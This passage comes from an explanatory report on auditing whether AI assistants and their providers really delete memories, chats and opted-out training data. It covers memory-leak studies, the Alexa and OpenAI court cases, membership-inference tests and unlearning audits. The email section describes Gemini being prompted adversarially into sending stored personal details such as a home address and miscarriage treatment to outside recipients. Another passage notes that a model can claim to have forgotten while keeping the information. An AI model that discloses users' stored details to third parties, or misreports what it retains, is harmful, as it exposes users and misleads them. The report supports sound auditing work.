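This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI broke its promise, because ChatGPT may have used a store that the researchers didn't clear. They deleted the chats and the saved memories, but their list of steps doesn't include turning off "Reference chat history". According to its help page, OpenAI schedules information remembered from past chats for deletion when the user turns off that setting. OpenAI also schedules deleted chats for removal from its systems within 30 days, and it warns that changes to memory can take time to spread.

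If the leaks stopped when the questions were repeated after more than 30 days, slow deletion would be the likely explanation. Continued leaks would be much harder for OpenAI to explain. Testing a second set of accounts with "Reference chat history" turned off would show whether the leaks came from that store.

The results for Claude may already be out of date. Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude now saves memories during a chat and, by default, leaves out sensitive subjects such as health. Users had until 9 September 2026 to export their old memories, so the researchers probably tested the older version.

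If so, deleting all the chats should have emptied Claude's summary within a day, but 21 details were still visible in the second state. The researchers may have looked too soon, or the deletion may have failed.

The researchers don't report a response from any of the five companies.

### Judging errors and lucky guesses

The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to decide which answers counted as leaks in the final results. On 500 answers that people had also labeled, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 99% of the time, compared with 94% for a smaller model.

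If GPT-4.1 wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as leaks, it would report about five leaks in 498 answers from an assistant that had forgotten everything. An error of that size matters little for ChatGPT, which leaked in about 133 of 498 answers. Claude's 0.6% is only about three answers, so this evidence can't distinguish its rate from zero.

The real rate of false alarms could be lower, because some of the judge's errors may have been leaks that it missed. The judge, GPT-4.1, found no leaks in about 500 of Gemini's answers, which also suggests a lower rate. By the rule of three, it probably raises false alarms on fewer than 0.6% of similar answers. But a person could settle the matter for Claude in a few minutes by reading the three answers.

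Small errors affect the count of stored details more, because one mistake is enough to mark a detail as stored. With six answers per detail and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, about 6% of details would wrongly count as stored, or about five of the 83. That is as many as seemed to be missing from Claude's list.

Guessing is a more serious problem. An assistant is very unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis, but relationship status and gender have only a few common answers. ChatGPT's leaks after deletion included both kinds of detail. Some questions may also reveal part of the answer, since asking about "my job promotion" implies there was one. The indirect questions that require an immediate answer probably encourage guessing even more.

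The researchers tried to prevent correct guesses by choosing unusual values and checking them with GPT-2, an older language model. But they don't describe any control accounts, which would let a tester subtract the guesses. Suppose an assistant gives the correct relationship status in 40% of answers after deletion, and the control account gives it in 30%. Only the difference, about 10 percentage points, would be evidence of memory.

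Memory could also build up again during the test if it stays on while the tester asks questions. A leaked answer becomes part of a new chat, which the assistant can use to answer the next question, so one surviving detail could produce several leaks. Testers can avoid this by deleting each test chat or using a separate account for each question, though separate accounts quickly become expensive.

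The 498 answers are not independent trials, because they concern only two invented people. Suppose each person had one account, and deletion either works or fails for a whole account. Even if deletion worked for both, the failure rate across accounts could be as high as 78%, with 95% confidence. The audit is good evidence that deletion can fail, but it can't show how many users are affected.

### Comparing with an assistant that never knew

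Control accounts matter even more when a user deletes one detail but keeps the rest of a conversation, because the detail may still be inferred from the remaining messages. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a Gemini conversation in which a user removed every message that mentioned Paris, but the information survived indirectly in the other messages. The same paper shows that asking ChatGPT to forget something does not remove it.

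In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) tested selective deletion on Gemma 3, a model Google lets anyone download, so he could inspect its memory directly. In one example, a user describes three bicycles, later reports buying a fourth, and then asks the assistant to forget the purchase. An assistant that had never heard about the purchase would say the user owns three. Checking for that answer is a better test than checking whether the assistant says it doesn't know, because a model can learn to say that while keeping the information.

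Ramesh removed the stored data for the unwanted exchange, then compared the result with a fresh run of the same conversation without that exchange. The edited model revealed fewer deleted answers than a model he had only told to forget. But a statistical attack could still distinguish some edited memories from memories that had never held the information. This may be partly because a model uses earlier messages when it processes later ones, so a deleted exchange can leave traces in the data that remains.

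He used small models and a memory system of his own design, so his results don't show how ChatGPT or Gemini behaves. Outsiders can still use the comparison by giving two accounts the same conversations but leaving one detail out of the second. They then delete the detail from the first account. If the deletion works, both accounts should answer questions about the detail in roughly the same way.

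### What the assistant knows and what the provider stores

A leak that isn't a lucky guess shows that some trace of the detail survives, but it doesn't show where. The source could be a saved memory, a summary, an old chat awaiting deletion, or a connected app. Google says users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app should delete the chats and disconnect the app, because either can supply the information again. Gemini's answers may not change for days after a user deletes an email.

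An assistant's failure to recall information is even weaker evidence that the provider has erased it, since a provider can store information that its assistant can't use. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, and Google keeps the chats that its reviewers have read. An assistant could get a perfect score after deletion while the provider still held these copies. Finding them requires other methods, which the next section covers.

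An assistant may also withhold a detail by refusing to answer. In *FORGETMENOT*, Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of its answers to indirect questions, more often than any other assistant. After deletion, Gemini had a clean result on direct questions but still gave the correct detail in 2.9% of its answers to indirect ones, which makes the clean result less reassuring. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, but there were too many to ignore.

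Even in research systems whose memory can be inspected directly, asking questions reveals only part of what is stored. *MemAudit* (2026) compared how much researchers could reconstruct about a user from an agent's entire memory and from the few entries a search returned. They could reconstruct substantially less from the search results, and the systems ranked differently on the two measures. An assistant that can answer few questions about a user may therefore store a lot about them but search it poorly.

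### Stored facts in outgoing emails

*FORGETMENOT* also tested whether details from memory could reach other people. The researchers gave Gemini access to email, left all of its memory in place, and used prompts designed to make it include personal details in messages. They then read the messages that arrived and counted a detail as leaked only if it had not appeared in the current conversation.

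The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 details reached the recipient at least once. The leaked details included a home address, a mother's maiden name, immigration status and medical treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked into the emails less often, at a rate of about 10%.

This method avoids some of the problems with questioning, because the tester can see exactly what left the account. The rate may still be inflated, since Gemini could have found a detail in an email it had sent earlier in the test, though that wouldn't explain the first time each detail leaked.

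The invented users had pasted in text that encouraged storage, and the prompts were adversarial, so the 31.9% is also not an estimate for everyday emails. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants didn't complete such tasks by themselves.

Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly". But a user who lets Gemini remember a miscarriage to get more suitable answers has not obviously agreed to let it share that information with someone else. Deleting the memory would not remove the email from the recipient's inbox.

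## Testing whether deleted data is gone

When a chat disappears from the screen, the user knows only that the app has stopped displaying it. Erasing the stored copies takes longer, and a provider can fail to erase them for years without any user noticing.

### What happens after someone presses delete

Deletion in a large online service usually follows four steps.

1. The app marks the chat as deleted and stops showing it.
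2. The provider queues a job to remove the data, often with a delay so that staff can undo mistakes.
3. The job goes from system to system, erasing the copies that match the chat or the account.
4. Backups expire as they age. If engineers restore a system from a backup made before the deletion, the chat comes back until someone deletes it again.

At OpenAI, the delay and the removal together should take no more than 30 days. In a court motion, the publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) quote the company describing a "30-day preservation period for even stuff that has been designated for deletion". They add that OpenAI keeps recent chats in searchable tables during this time, so it may still be able to find a chat easily the day after a user deletes it.

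Most surviving copies are missed at the third step, because the deletion job can erase only what its designers programmed it to find. A voice request produces a transcript as well as a recording, and a chat may produce a title, a safety score or a saved memory. Each may be a separate record that needs its own deletion instruction. Engineers may also have copied data into another database to improve the product, and the job will skip that database if nobody added it to the job's list.

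Review copies, such as the chats that Google disconnects from users' accounts, escape because a job that searches by account cannot find them.

### The Alexa case

In May 2023, the US Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission over data from Alexa. The department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) describes two deletion failures, one involving transcripts and the other location data.

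Alexa saved each request as both audio and text, and by default Amazon kept both forever. Amazon told users on the settings page that they could delete recordings one at a time, all at once or automatically. Until mid-2019, according to the complaint, when users deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript, which it could still use to improve its products.

When a user chose "delete recording", the play button and the written text both disappeared from the screen. Anyone watching would have concluded that Amazon had deleted the audio and the transcript, although Amazon could have argued that it had promised to delete only the recording.

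Amazon told users of the Alexa phone app that they could delete their location data at any time. The complaint alleges that on many occasions between January 2018 and early 2022, deletion requests left some of that data in secondary storage. Amazon employees regularly used the data in that storage to improve Alexa.

| Date | What Amazon did, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Discovered that location data was surviving deletion |
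| October 2018 | Treated the problem as fixed |
| April 2019 | Discovered that it was not fixed |
| September 2019 | Took corrective action, then found more deletion errors |
| August 2020 to February 2021 | Found errors on three more occasions |
| Early 2022 | Found further errors |

When the complaint was filed, Amazon had not told the affected users. The data was also open to misuse inside the company. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to Alexa voice recordings, and roughly half of them had no business need for it.

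Some of the recordings came from children, more than 800,000 of whom had their own Alexa profiles. American law lets companies keep young children's data only for as long as reasonably necessary, and requires them to delete it when a parent asks. The Justice Department argued that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a child's question, and that none of Amazon's stated purposes required keeping it forever.

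Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *Amazon Hit With $25m Fine Over How it Handles Children’s Data*, Amazon disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law. No court tested the evidence, but the complaint states that "Amazon itself determined" that location data had survived, which suggests that this finding came from the company's own records.

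The order has several main terms:

- Amazon must delete voice and location data when users ask, and voice data now explicitly includes full transcripts.
- It must delete children's data from profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again.
- It may not misrepresent what it keeps or what users can delete, and it must explain how to request deletion.
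- It must run a privacy program for location data for 20 years and test the safeguards at least once a year.
- It may not use deleted data to create or improve a model or other product.

The ban on using deleted data does not apply to products that Amazon built before it processed the deletion, so a speech model already trained on a child's recordings could stay in use. The order's definition of voice data also excludes recordings and transcripts that nobody could reasonably link to a person, so Amazon may keep properly anonymized copies.

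The FTC used the case to advise other companies to also delete the relevant files in "back-ups, separate databases, or other locations." That advice applies to both failures, because each time Amazon deleted the copy users could see but missed another.

### When a court stops deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was deleting some of those logs, partly because users had asked it to.

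In an *Order* of 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

Three days later, Wang explained her concern by describing a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If such users delete more than others do, the remaining chats would understate the copying. In a brief filed that month, OpenAI (2025) called the idea speculative and said that even the publishers estimated only 0.006% of the data might be relevant. It offered to test the idea by comparing a random sample of the chats it normally kept with a sample that also included chats it would normally delete.

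That experiment seems sensible, but the publishers rejected the proposal. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 26 June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported.

The order did not cover every customer. The table is based on OpenAI's public account of the dispute, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). Businesses use OpenAI's models in their own products through the API.

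| Service | OpenAI's normal rule | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Removes deleted chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Removes deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Lets administrators set the storage period, and removes deleted chats within 30 days | No |
| API on ordinary terms | Removes prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
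| API with zero data retention | Never logs prompts or answers | No |

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The company still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were.

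In October 2025, OpenAI said the remaining data came from April to September of that year and that only a small legal and security team could access it. A person who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have seen it disappear as usual, even though OpenAI had to keep a copy. This did not break OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days, which has an exception for legal duties, and the software had not malfunctioned.

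### Twenty million chats for the publishers

The publishers also demanded a sample of chats to search, which is easy to confuse with the deleted chats that OpenAI was holding. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later requested 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. That period ended before the preservation order, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not handing over the data held under that order "at this time".

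OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, and Wang ordered it to. The company delivered the chats in December 2025, with names and other private details removed, and lost its appeal in January 2026. News Plaintiffs count 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions later that January.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say 78 million of these are conversations from which OpenAI had already removed identifying details. If a user deleted an original conversation after OpenAI made a copy without those details, a deletion job that searched by account would probably have missed the copy. The publishers' motion doesn't establish whether this happened.

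The same motion, filed in July 2026, asks the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly continuing to delete chats after Wang told it to stop. The publishers allege that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chosen chats because it had deleted the originals while the order was in force. OpenAI responded that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

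If the allegation is true, OpenAI disobeyed the court but kept its ordinary deletion promise to many of the affected users. That would be some of the best public evidence that ChatGPT's delete button leads to real deletion. However, the allegation comes from OpenAI's opponents, and much of the testimony is blacked out in the public copy of their motion. A chat's absence from one data store also wouldn't show that OpenAI had erased every other copy.

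### What an outsider can try

The Justice Department wrote that Alexa users had "no way of determining whether Amazon has fully satisfied their deletion requests". Outsiders have a few ways to detect a failed deletion, but none can show that a deletion was complete.

The most useful test is a data-access request, in which someone asks a company for the personal data it holds about them. European law gives people this right and normally gives the company a month to reply. To test a voice assistant, the tester could tell it about an invented tortoise named Pellworth Oriel, then make a first request before deleting anything. The reply should show which data the company admits to holding, such as the audio, the transcript, and the time and place of the recording.

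The tester then deletes the recording, waits until after the provider's deadline, and makes a second request. The tester also makes both requests from a comparison account, which has its own invented pet, but deletes nothing from it. If the second replies include the comparison pet but not Pellworth Oriel, deletion has worked in the systems the company searched. If the audio is gone but the transcript remains, the tester has found the same fault as in the Alexa case.

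The timing of the company's search can distort the result. If the tester makes the second request right after deletion and the company takes a month to reply, a 30-day removal job may finish before the company searches for the data. The tester should therefore ask when the company ran the search.

The bigger weakness is that an access request can miss the same copies as the deletion job. If both rely on the same list of systems, both will miss a database left off that list. An access request to Amazon in 2018 might well have missed the location data that survived in secondary storage. And if a company has removed a person's name from a review copy, it can't easily match that copy to the person's request.

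A tester can check for retained data without relying on the company's search by planting contact details. The tester creates a new email address, mentions it in one chat and uses it nowhere else. If the address receives a message after the deletion deadline, somebody still has a copy. The message doesn't prove that the chatbot's provider kept the address, because it might have come from an advertising company that received the address before the deletion. If no message arrives, the tester has learned very little, because companies store a great deal of data that they never use to contact anyone. The tester also learns very little if the assistant doesn't reveal the deleted data when questioned.

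The tester can also put questions to the provider in writing:

- Which systems does the deletion job cover, and does it remove transcripts, summaries and review copies?
- When does the deadline start, and how long do backups last after it?
- How does the provider find out that a deletion has failed?
- After restoring a backup, does it repeat the deletions made since?

A precise answer from the provider gives the tester a clearer promise to check, and a vague one may show that the provider won't confirm everything on its help page. An honest answer can still be wrong. Between October 2018 and April 2019, Amazon believed it had fixed its problem with deleting location data, so an employee could have told a customer in good faith that deletion worked.

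### Contracts that promise to store nothing

Some businesses can avoid most of these problems by buying a service that promises not to store their data. Under the zero-retention terms for its API, OpenAI does not log prompts and answers or keep them so that an application can continue from earlier work. If OpenAI keeps this promise, it has no stored copy that a deletion job could miss or a court could order it to preserve.

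The court's 2025 order also exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, but OpenAI does store Enterprise chats for as long as the customer's administrators choose, so another court could order it to preserve them. An order to preserve existing data can't recover a prompt that OpenAI never stored, although a court might try to make a company start storing prompts.

The words "zero retention" also cover less than they suggest:

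- The customer needs a separate agreement. On the ordinary API, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days, or longer if the law requires it.
- The terms apply only to particular endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches each of the API's functions. A business can have the agreement and still send data to an endpoint that stores it.
- The choice of model can matter. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its Mythos-class models seems to leave no room for zero retention.
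- The promise does not bind the business that buys the service. A clinic could run its chatbot on a zero-retention API and store every patient's messages in its own database.

On its public page, OpenAI includes an exception for legal duties in every storage rule but the one for zero retention. The signed agreement sets the terms, so a customer should check it for exceptions, such as safety review, before assuming that no data is kept.

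A business can run a simple test by sending a prompt that contains a canary, then asking the service to continue the exchange without resending the earlier text. If the reply contains the canary, something has stored it, but the business must rule out its own software before concluding that the provider did. Even if the reply doesn't contain the canary, the provider could still have a copy in a log that the model never reads.

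## Testing whether a training opt-out was honoured

A provider with good records can check whether it still has a deleted chat, but it may be unable to check whether it trained on a chat, because the chat may have lost its link to the user by the time it reaches a training set. For this reason, OpenAI could not give two mathematicians a complete answer in September 2026 about whether it had trained on their chats.

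Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had put their unpublished drafts on the mathematics of fluids into OpenAI's Codex. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a new model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the same area. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, but said he was not accusing anyone. He says that OpenAI's staff told him the model did not look up user data, and that they did not answer when he asked again about training.

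OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denied that the company's researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It called an indirect influence unlikely but said the company "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. A day later, OpenAI told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Both statements can be true, because the later one covers only Buckmaster's use of Codex over those two months.

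Andreas Thom, another mathematician, had a similar exchange with OpenAI about a different proof. Notebookcheck reports that he asked whether his ChatGPT conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. He received a one-line denial, which he argues addressed only direct access.

OpenAI's statement on Navier–Stokes doesn't mention whether Buckmaster or Alpöge had opted out, so the dispute isn't evidence that an opt-out failed. But anyone checking whether their own opt-out worked faces the same difficulty.

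### From the switch to the training set

For an opt-out to work, the user's choice has to reach the software that selects training data. A typical route would have five steps.

1. The user turns the switch off, and the provider saves this choice as a flag on the account.
2. The provider stores each chat with a link to the account, a copy of the flag, or both.
3. When engineers build a training set, a filter reads the flags and leaves out the chats of people who opted out.
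4. Other software removes names and identifying details from the remaining chats and cuts their links to the accounts.
5. Engineers train on the text itself, or use it to write new examples and practice tasks.

The opt-out filter has to run before chats are separated from user accounts. If a chat is separated in May and the user opts out in June, the provider may have no way to find that chat and remove it. OpenAI's deletion rules have the same limit. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, they exempt chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account.

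The effect of an accidental reset also depends on which flag the filter reads. If each chat stores the setting from the day it was written, a reset exposes only the chats written while the switch is on. If the filter instead looks up the account's current setting, a one-day reset could let in months of older chats if engineers built a training set that day. OpenAI's promise about "new" conversations would fit the first design, while Anthropic's promise to leave out earlier chats as well seems to require something closer to the second.

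| How the opt-out fails | Example | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The flag changes | An update turns training back on | The switch is on again |
| The flag doesn't cover the product | Codex has a separate switch for full working environments | A second switch in another menu |
| An exception overrides the flag | The user rates an answer | Nothing after the click |
| The opt-out comes too late | The chat has already lost its link to the account | Nothing |
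| The filter misses a copy | Engineers reuse an old export of chats | Nothing |

Notebookcheck reports that conversations with OpenAI's support service are also an exception to the opt-out, like chats rated with a thumbs-up. If the training setting in a personal account is changed to on, OpenAI may train on information from connected apps, such as Gmail, as well as on chats.

### Reports that ChatGPT's switch turned itself back on

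*ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on the small anonymous blog The AI Downside, describes a thread from 9 and 10 September on the technology forum Hacker News about whether OpenAI kept turning training back on. The person who started the thread had switched training off, noted when, and later found it on. Another user had turned it off the week before and "checked this morning and voila, it was on". A third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app.

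Other users, several of them in the European Union, said their switches had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes great care over privacy, but did not explain the reports.

OpenAI offers two ways to opt out of training, a switch in ChatGPT and a request form in its privacy portal. In a separate argument that week, the developer Edoardo Contente complained that having both made it look as though OpenAI might train on the chats of people who had used only one. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called that "flatly false" and said either was enough. If so, the switch could still be on for someone who had opted out through the portal, even though OpenAI was not training on their chats.

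The Hacker News reports are good reasons to investigate, starting with what happens when someone resubscribes. They can't show how often the switch resets, because people whose switch stayed off had less reason to post. Suppose one in a million users wrongly remembered turning it off. Among 100 million users, that would be 100 people, enough to fill a thread. Some posters may have checked a different account from the one they had changed. A different device shouldn't matter, since OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* says the setting belongs to the account.

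Even a proven reset of the opt-out setting wouldn't show that OpenAI trained on anyone's chats. The screen might display the wrong value while the stored flag remains correct, or the user might notice the change and opt out again before engineers build the next training set. Chats could also be used for training even if the switch has displayed "off" for years, because the filter that excludes opted-out chats might not check the setting.

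A tester could check fairly cheaply whether app updates or lapsed subscriptions turn training back on. They would turn training off in 60 new accounts, take dated screenshots, and then leave 20 accounts alone, update the app on 20, and let a paid subscription lapse on the last 20. If only the lapsed accounts reset, the lapse is fairly clearly the cause. If none of those 20 reset, the true reset rate for lapsed subscriptions could still be as high as about 14%. The tester could also ask OpenAI for any log it keeps of changes to the setting, which might show whether a person or an automatic process made each change.

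Reading the product's code is less reliable. In *Bug fix*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user cited a browser cookie value named "isOptedOut" as evidence about training consent. Someone who had read the page's code replied that the value seemed to control whether ChatGPT saved the user's name and email address in that cookie. The training preference was stored elsewhere.

### Why a familiar text proves little

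Since outsiders can't watch the filter, researchers have tried to detect training from the finished model. The usual method is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular text was in the training data. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and training tends to raise the probabilities of the texts it uses. For a text of *n* tokens, a simple score is the average

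score = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(token *i* | all earlier tokens).

A high score means the text was easy for the model to predict. The model may have been trained on that text, but a common topic, stock phrases or quotations from the web can also make text easy to predict.

Dates cause the same problem. If a tester compares old chats with chats written after the model's training ended, the newer ones will mention products and events that weren't in the training data. They will probably score lower even if the provider trained on nobody's chats. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr used clues such as dates in the texts, without using the model, to separate "training" texts from "other" texts. They did this better than the leading methods on eight published test datasets.

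Once researchers remove such clues, the tests become much weaker. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues used one of the strongest known methods, which trains many comparison models with and without particular texts. They tested models with up to a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In practical settings, a text from the training data outscored one from outside it less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many verdicts on individual texts were too unstable to be better than a coin toss. An outsider testing ChatGPT would not have those comparison models.

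*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection. To prove that a model trained on a text, a tester has to show that the text's score would be unlikely if it hadn't. That requires knowing how the same model would score the text without that training. Only the provider could build that version, and retraining a large model to settle a dispute would be extremely expensive. Testing other texts doesn't solve the problem, because the tester can't be sure that they are equally predictable or were absent from the training data.

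The Navier–Stokes dispute raises a similar problem. OpenAI points out that its proof differs significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same point, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The difference is evidence against copying, though it can't exclude a vaguer influence. Close similarity wouldn't have proved training either, since Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which a model could have learned from directly.

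### The rank test

Zhang, Das and colleagues propose getting around their own objection by choosing the text at random. The tester generates 100 strings by the same random process, for example by drawing 20 words from a dictionary for each, and picks one at random. They enter that string in a chat on an account that has opted out, and never type the other 99 anywhere. When the provider releases a model that could have trained on the chat, the tester scores all 100 strings.

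If the model never trained on the submitted string, nothing distinguishes it from the others, and it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Suppose *k* of the 99 unused strings score at least as well. The probability of a rank this good by chance is then at most

*p* = (1 + *k*)/100.

If none of the 99 unused strings scores as well as the one used in the chat, *p* is 0.01. If four do, *p* is 0.05. With 999 unused strings, the lowest possible value falls to 0.001, and this takes little extra work because the tester only has to score them. The topic and date no longer matter because chance alone decided which string went into the chat.

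The tester must fix the model and the scoring method in advance, because a low *p* is almost worthless if the tester tried ten models and reported only the best result. The same problem arises when many people run the test. If 1,000 people test a provider that respects every opt-out, about ten will get *p* = 0.01 by chance, and each could honestly publish an alarming screenshot.

A low *p* is also evidence only that the string reached the training data. It could have got there through a feedback click, a browser extension or a connected app, so the tester needs records that rule these out.

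### Why a clean result does not clear the provider

A single chat is a tiny part of what a model learns from. If a training set has 10 trillion tokens, a 50-token string is one part in 200 billion. Each training step averages the effects of many texts, and training on millions of later texts can erase the effect of one string.

Experiments with planted text suggest that detection depends heavily on repetition. For *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books into which they had inserted invented sentences. They could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times, but long ones repeated 1,000 times scored higher than unused ones about 75% of the time. Larger models generally memorise more, but in *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia could reliably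 detect random-looking strings in a 176-billion-parameter model only if the strings occurred at least 90 times.

The rank test can easily miss a weak effect. Suppose that a string the model has trained on outscores an unused string 70% of the time. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the submitted string will reach the top five of 100 in only about 18% of tests. It is better to submit many different strings, each with its own 99 unused ones, and average their ranks. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the tester would need roughly:

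| How often a trained string outscores an unused one | Strings to submit |
|---|---|
| 70% | 13 |
| 60% | 50 |
| 55% | 200 |

Repeating one string in hundreds of chats would leave a stronger trace, but providers often remove duplicates before training. They may also discard text that looks like nonsense. OpenAI says it reduces personal information in its training data, so it might remove an invented name and address even if its opt-out filter had failed.

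Comparison accounts with training left on help here too, but the test may well miss their strings, because a provider that is allowed to train on a chat might not do so. If the test finds neither their strings nor the opted-out ones, that isn't evidence that the opt-out was honoured.

Testers may also be unable to get a score, because ChatGPT and similar products give users text, not the probabilities behind it. Some providers offer probabilities through developer services, but often only for text the model itself writes, and that model may differ from the one in the app. A tester can instead give the model the first half of a string and ask it to continue. If it produces ten random dictionary words in the correct order, that is almost conclusive evidence that it was trained on the string. But training can make a string slightly more predictable without making the model able to recite it,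 so this test misses even more cases than scoring does.

Indirect training could leave no trace of the string. If engineers turn a chat about a proof into a practice problem, the model may learn the mathematical idea without processing the user's words. Buckmaster's question was about ideas, so testing for a random string would not have settled it.

### Two companies that broke promises about photos

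The FTC has brought cases over the use of personal data in AI without relying on tests like these. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever, which could group pictures by the faces in them. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc.*, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on. Users in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the European Union had that choice from May 2018. For everyone else the feature was on by default, and they could not turn it off until April 2019.

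The FTC alleged that between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to train its own face-recognition technology, some of which it sold to businesses. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them until at least October 2019.

The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with any models or algorithms it had developed with faces from the app. The company also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Deleting only the photos would have let it keep any models or algorithms it had built with them. An order to delete a whole model is also much clearer than an order to remove some people's influence from it.

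The dating site OkCupid's privacy policy said it would share data only in the ways the policy described, or after telling users and letting them opt out. This is according to *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, a summary of the FTC's 2026 case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The FTC alleges that in September 2014 an outside AI company asked for large sets of OkCupid photos, and that OkCupid's leadership gave it access to nearly three million, with demographic and location data.

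The AI company was not a service provider to OkCupid and paid nothing. OkCupid signed no formal agreement with it and set no limits on what it could do with the photos, according to the complaint. Users got no chance to opt out. The FTC also accuses OkCupid and its parent company, Match, of trying to conceal the sharing.

The complaint contains a single charge of deception, which concerns the sharing itself, so the FTC didn't have to prove that anyone had trained a model on the photos. The settlement bans the companies from misrepresenting their use of data or how their privacy controls work, but includes no fine. It still needed a judge's approval when ArentFox Schiff wrote its summary. The AI company was not a defendant, and the terms ArentFox Schiff describes don't require deleting any model, whereas Everalbum's did.

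An opt-out in OkCupid's settings could not have helped much after 2014, because another company had the photos and OkCupid had no contract it could use to get them back.

### Checking that a model has forgotten

Some providers may eventually promise to remove a person's data from a model they have already trained. Researchers call this unlearning. The surest way is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but that is expensive, so many methods adjust the existing model instead.

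An outsider can't confirm unlearning by inspecting the finished model. A very simple "model" might be just the average of its training numbers. If those numbers are 2, 4 and 6, the model is 4, and retraining it without the 4 gives 4 again. An outsider who saw only the result couldn't tell whether the company had removed the number or done nothing.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a similar problem affects real neural networks. Training proceeds in small steps, each based on the average effect of a batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same effect. A company that trained on a person's data could therefore produce a plausible training record that leaves that data out. The researchers concluded that a model's parameters can't prove that data has been unlearned, and that auditors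 can check only the claim that the company followed a particular procedure.

Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues challenged part of this in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). They found conditions under which no other batch could produce exactly the same step, and those conditions held at every point of training they checked. The earlier substitutes had matched only approximately, and small errors grew into noticeable differences as training continued. This makes forged records easier to catch, but the auditor needs exact copies of the model saved during training, which users don't have. It also doesn't make a check of the final model alone reliable.

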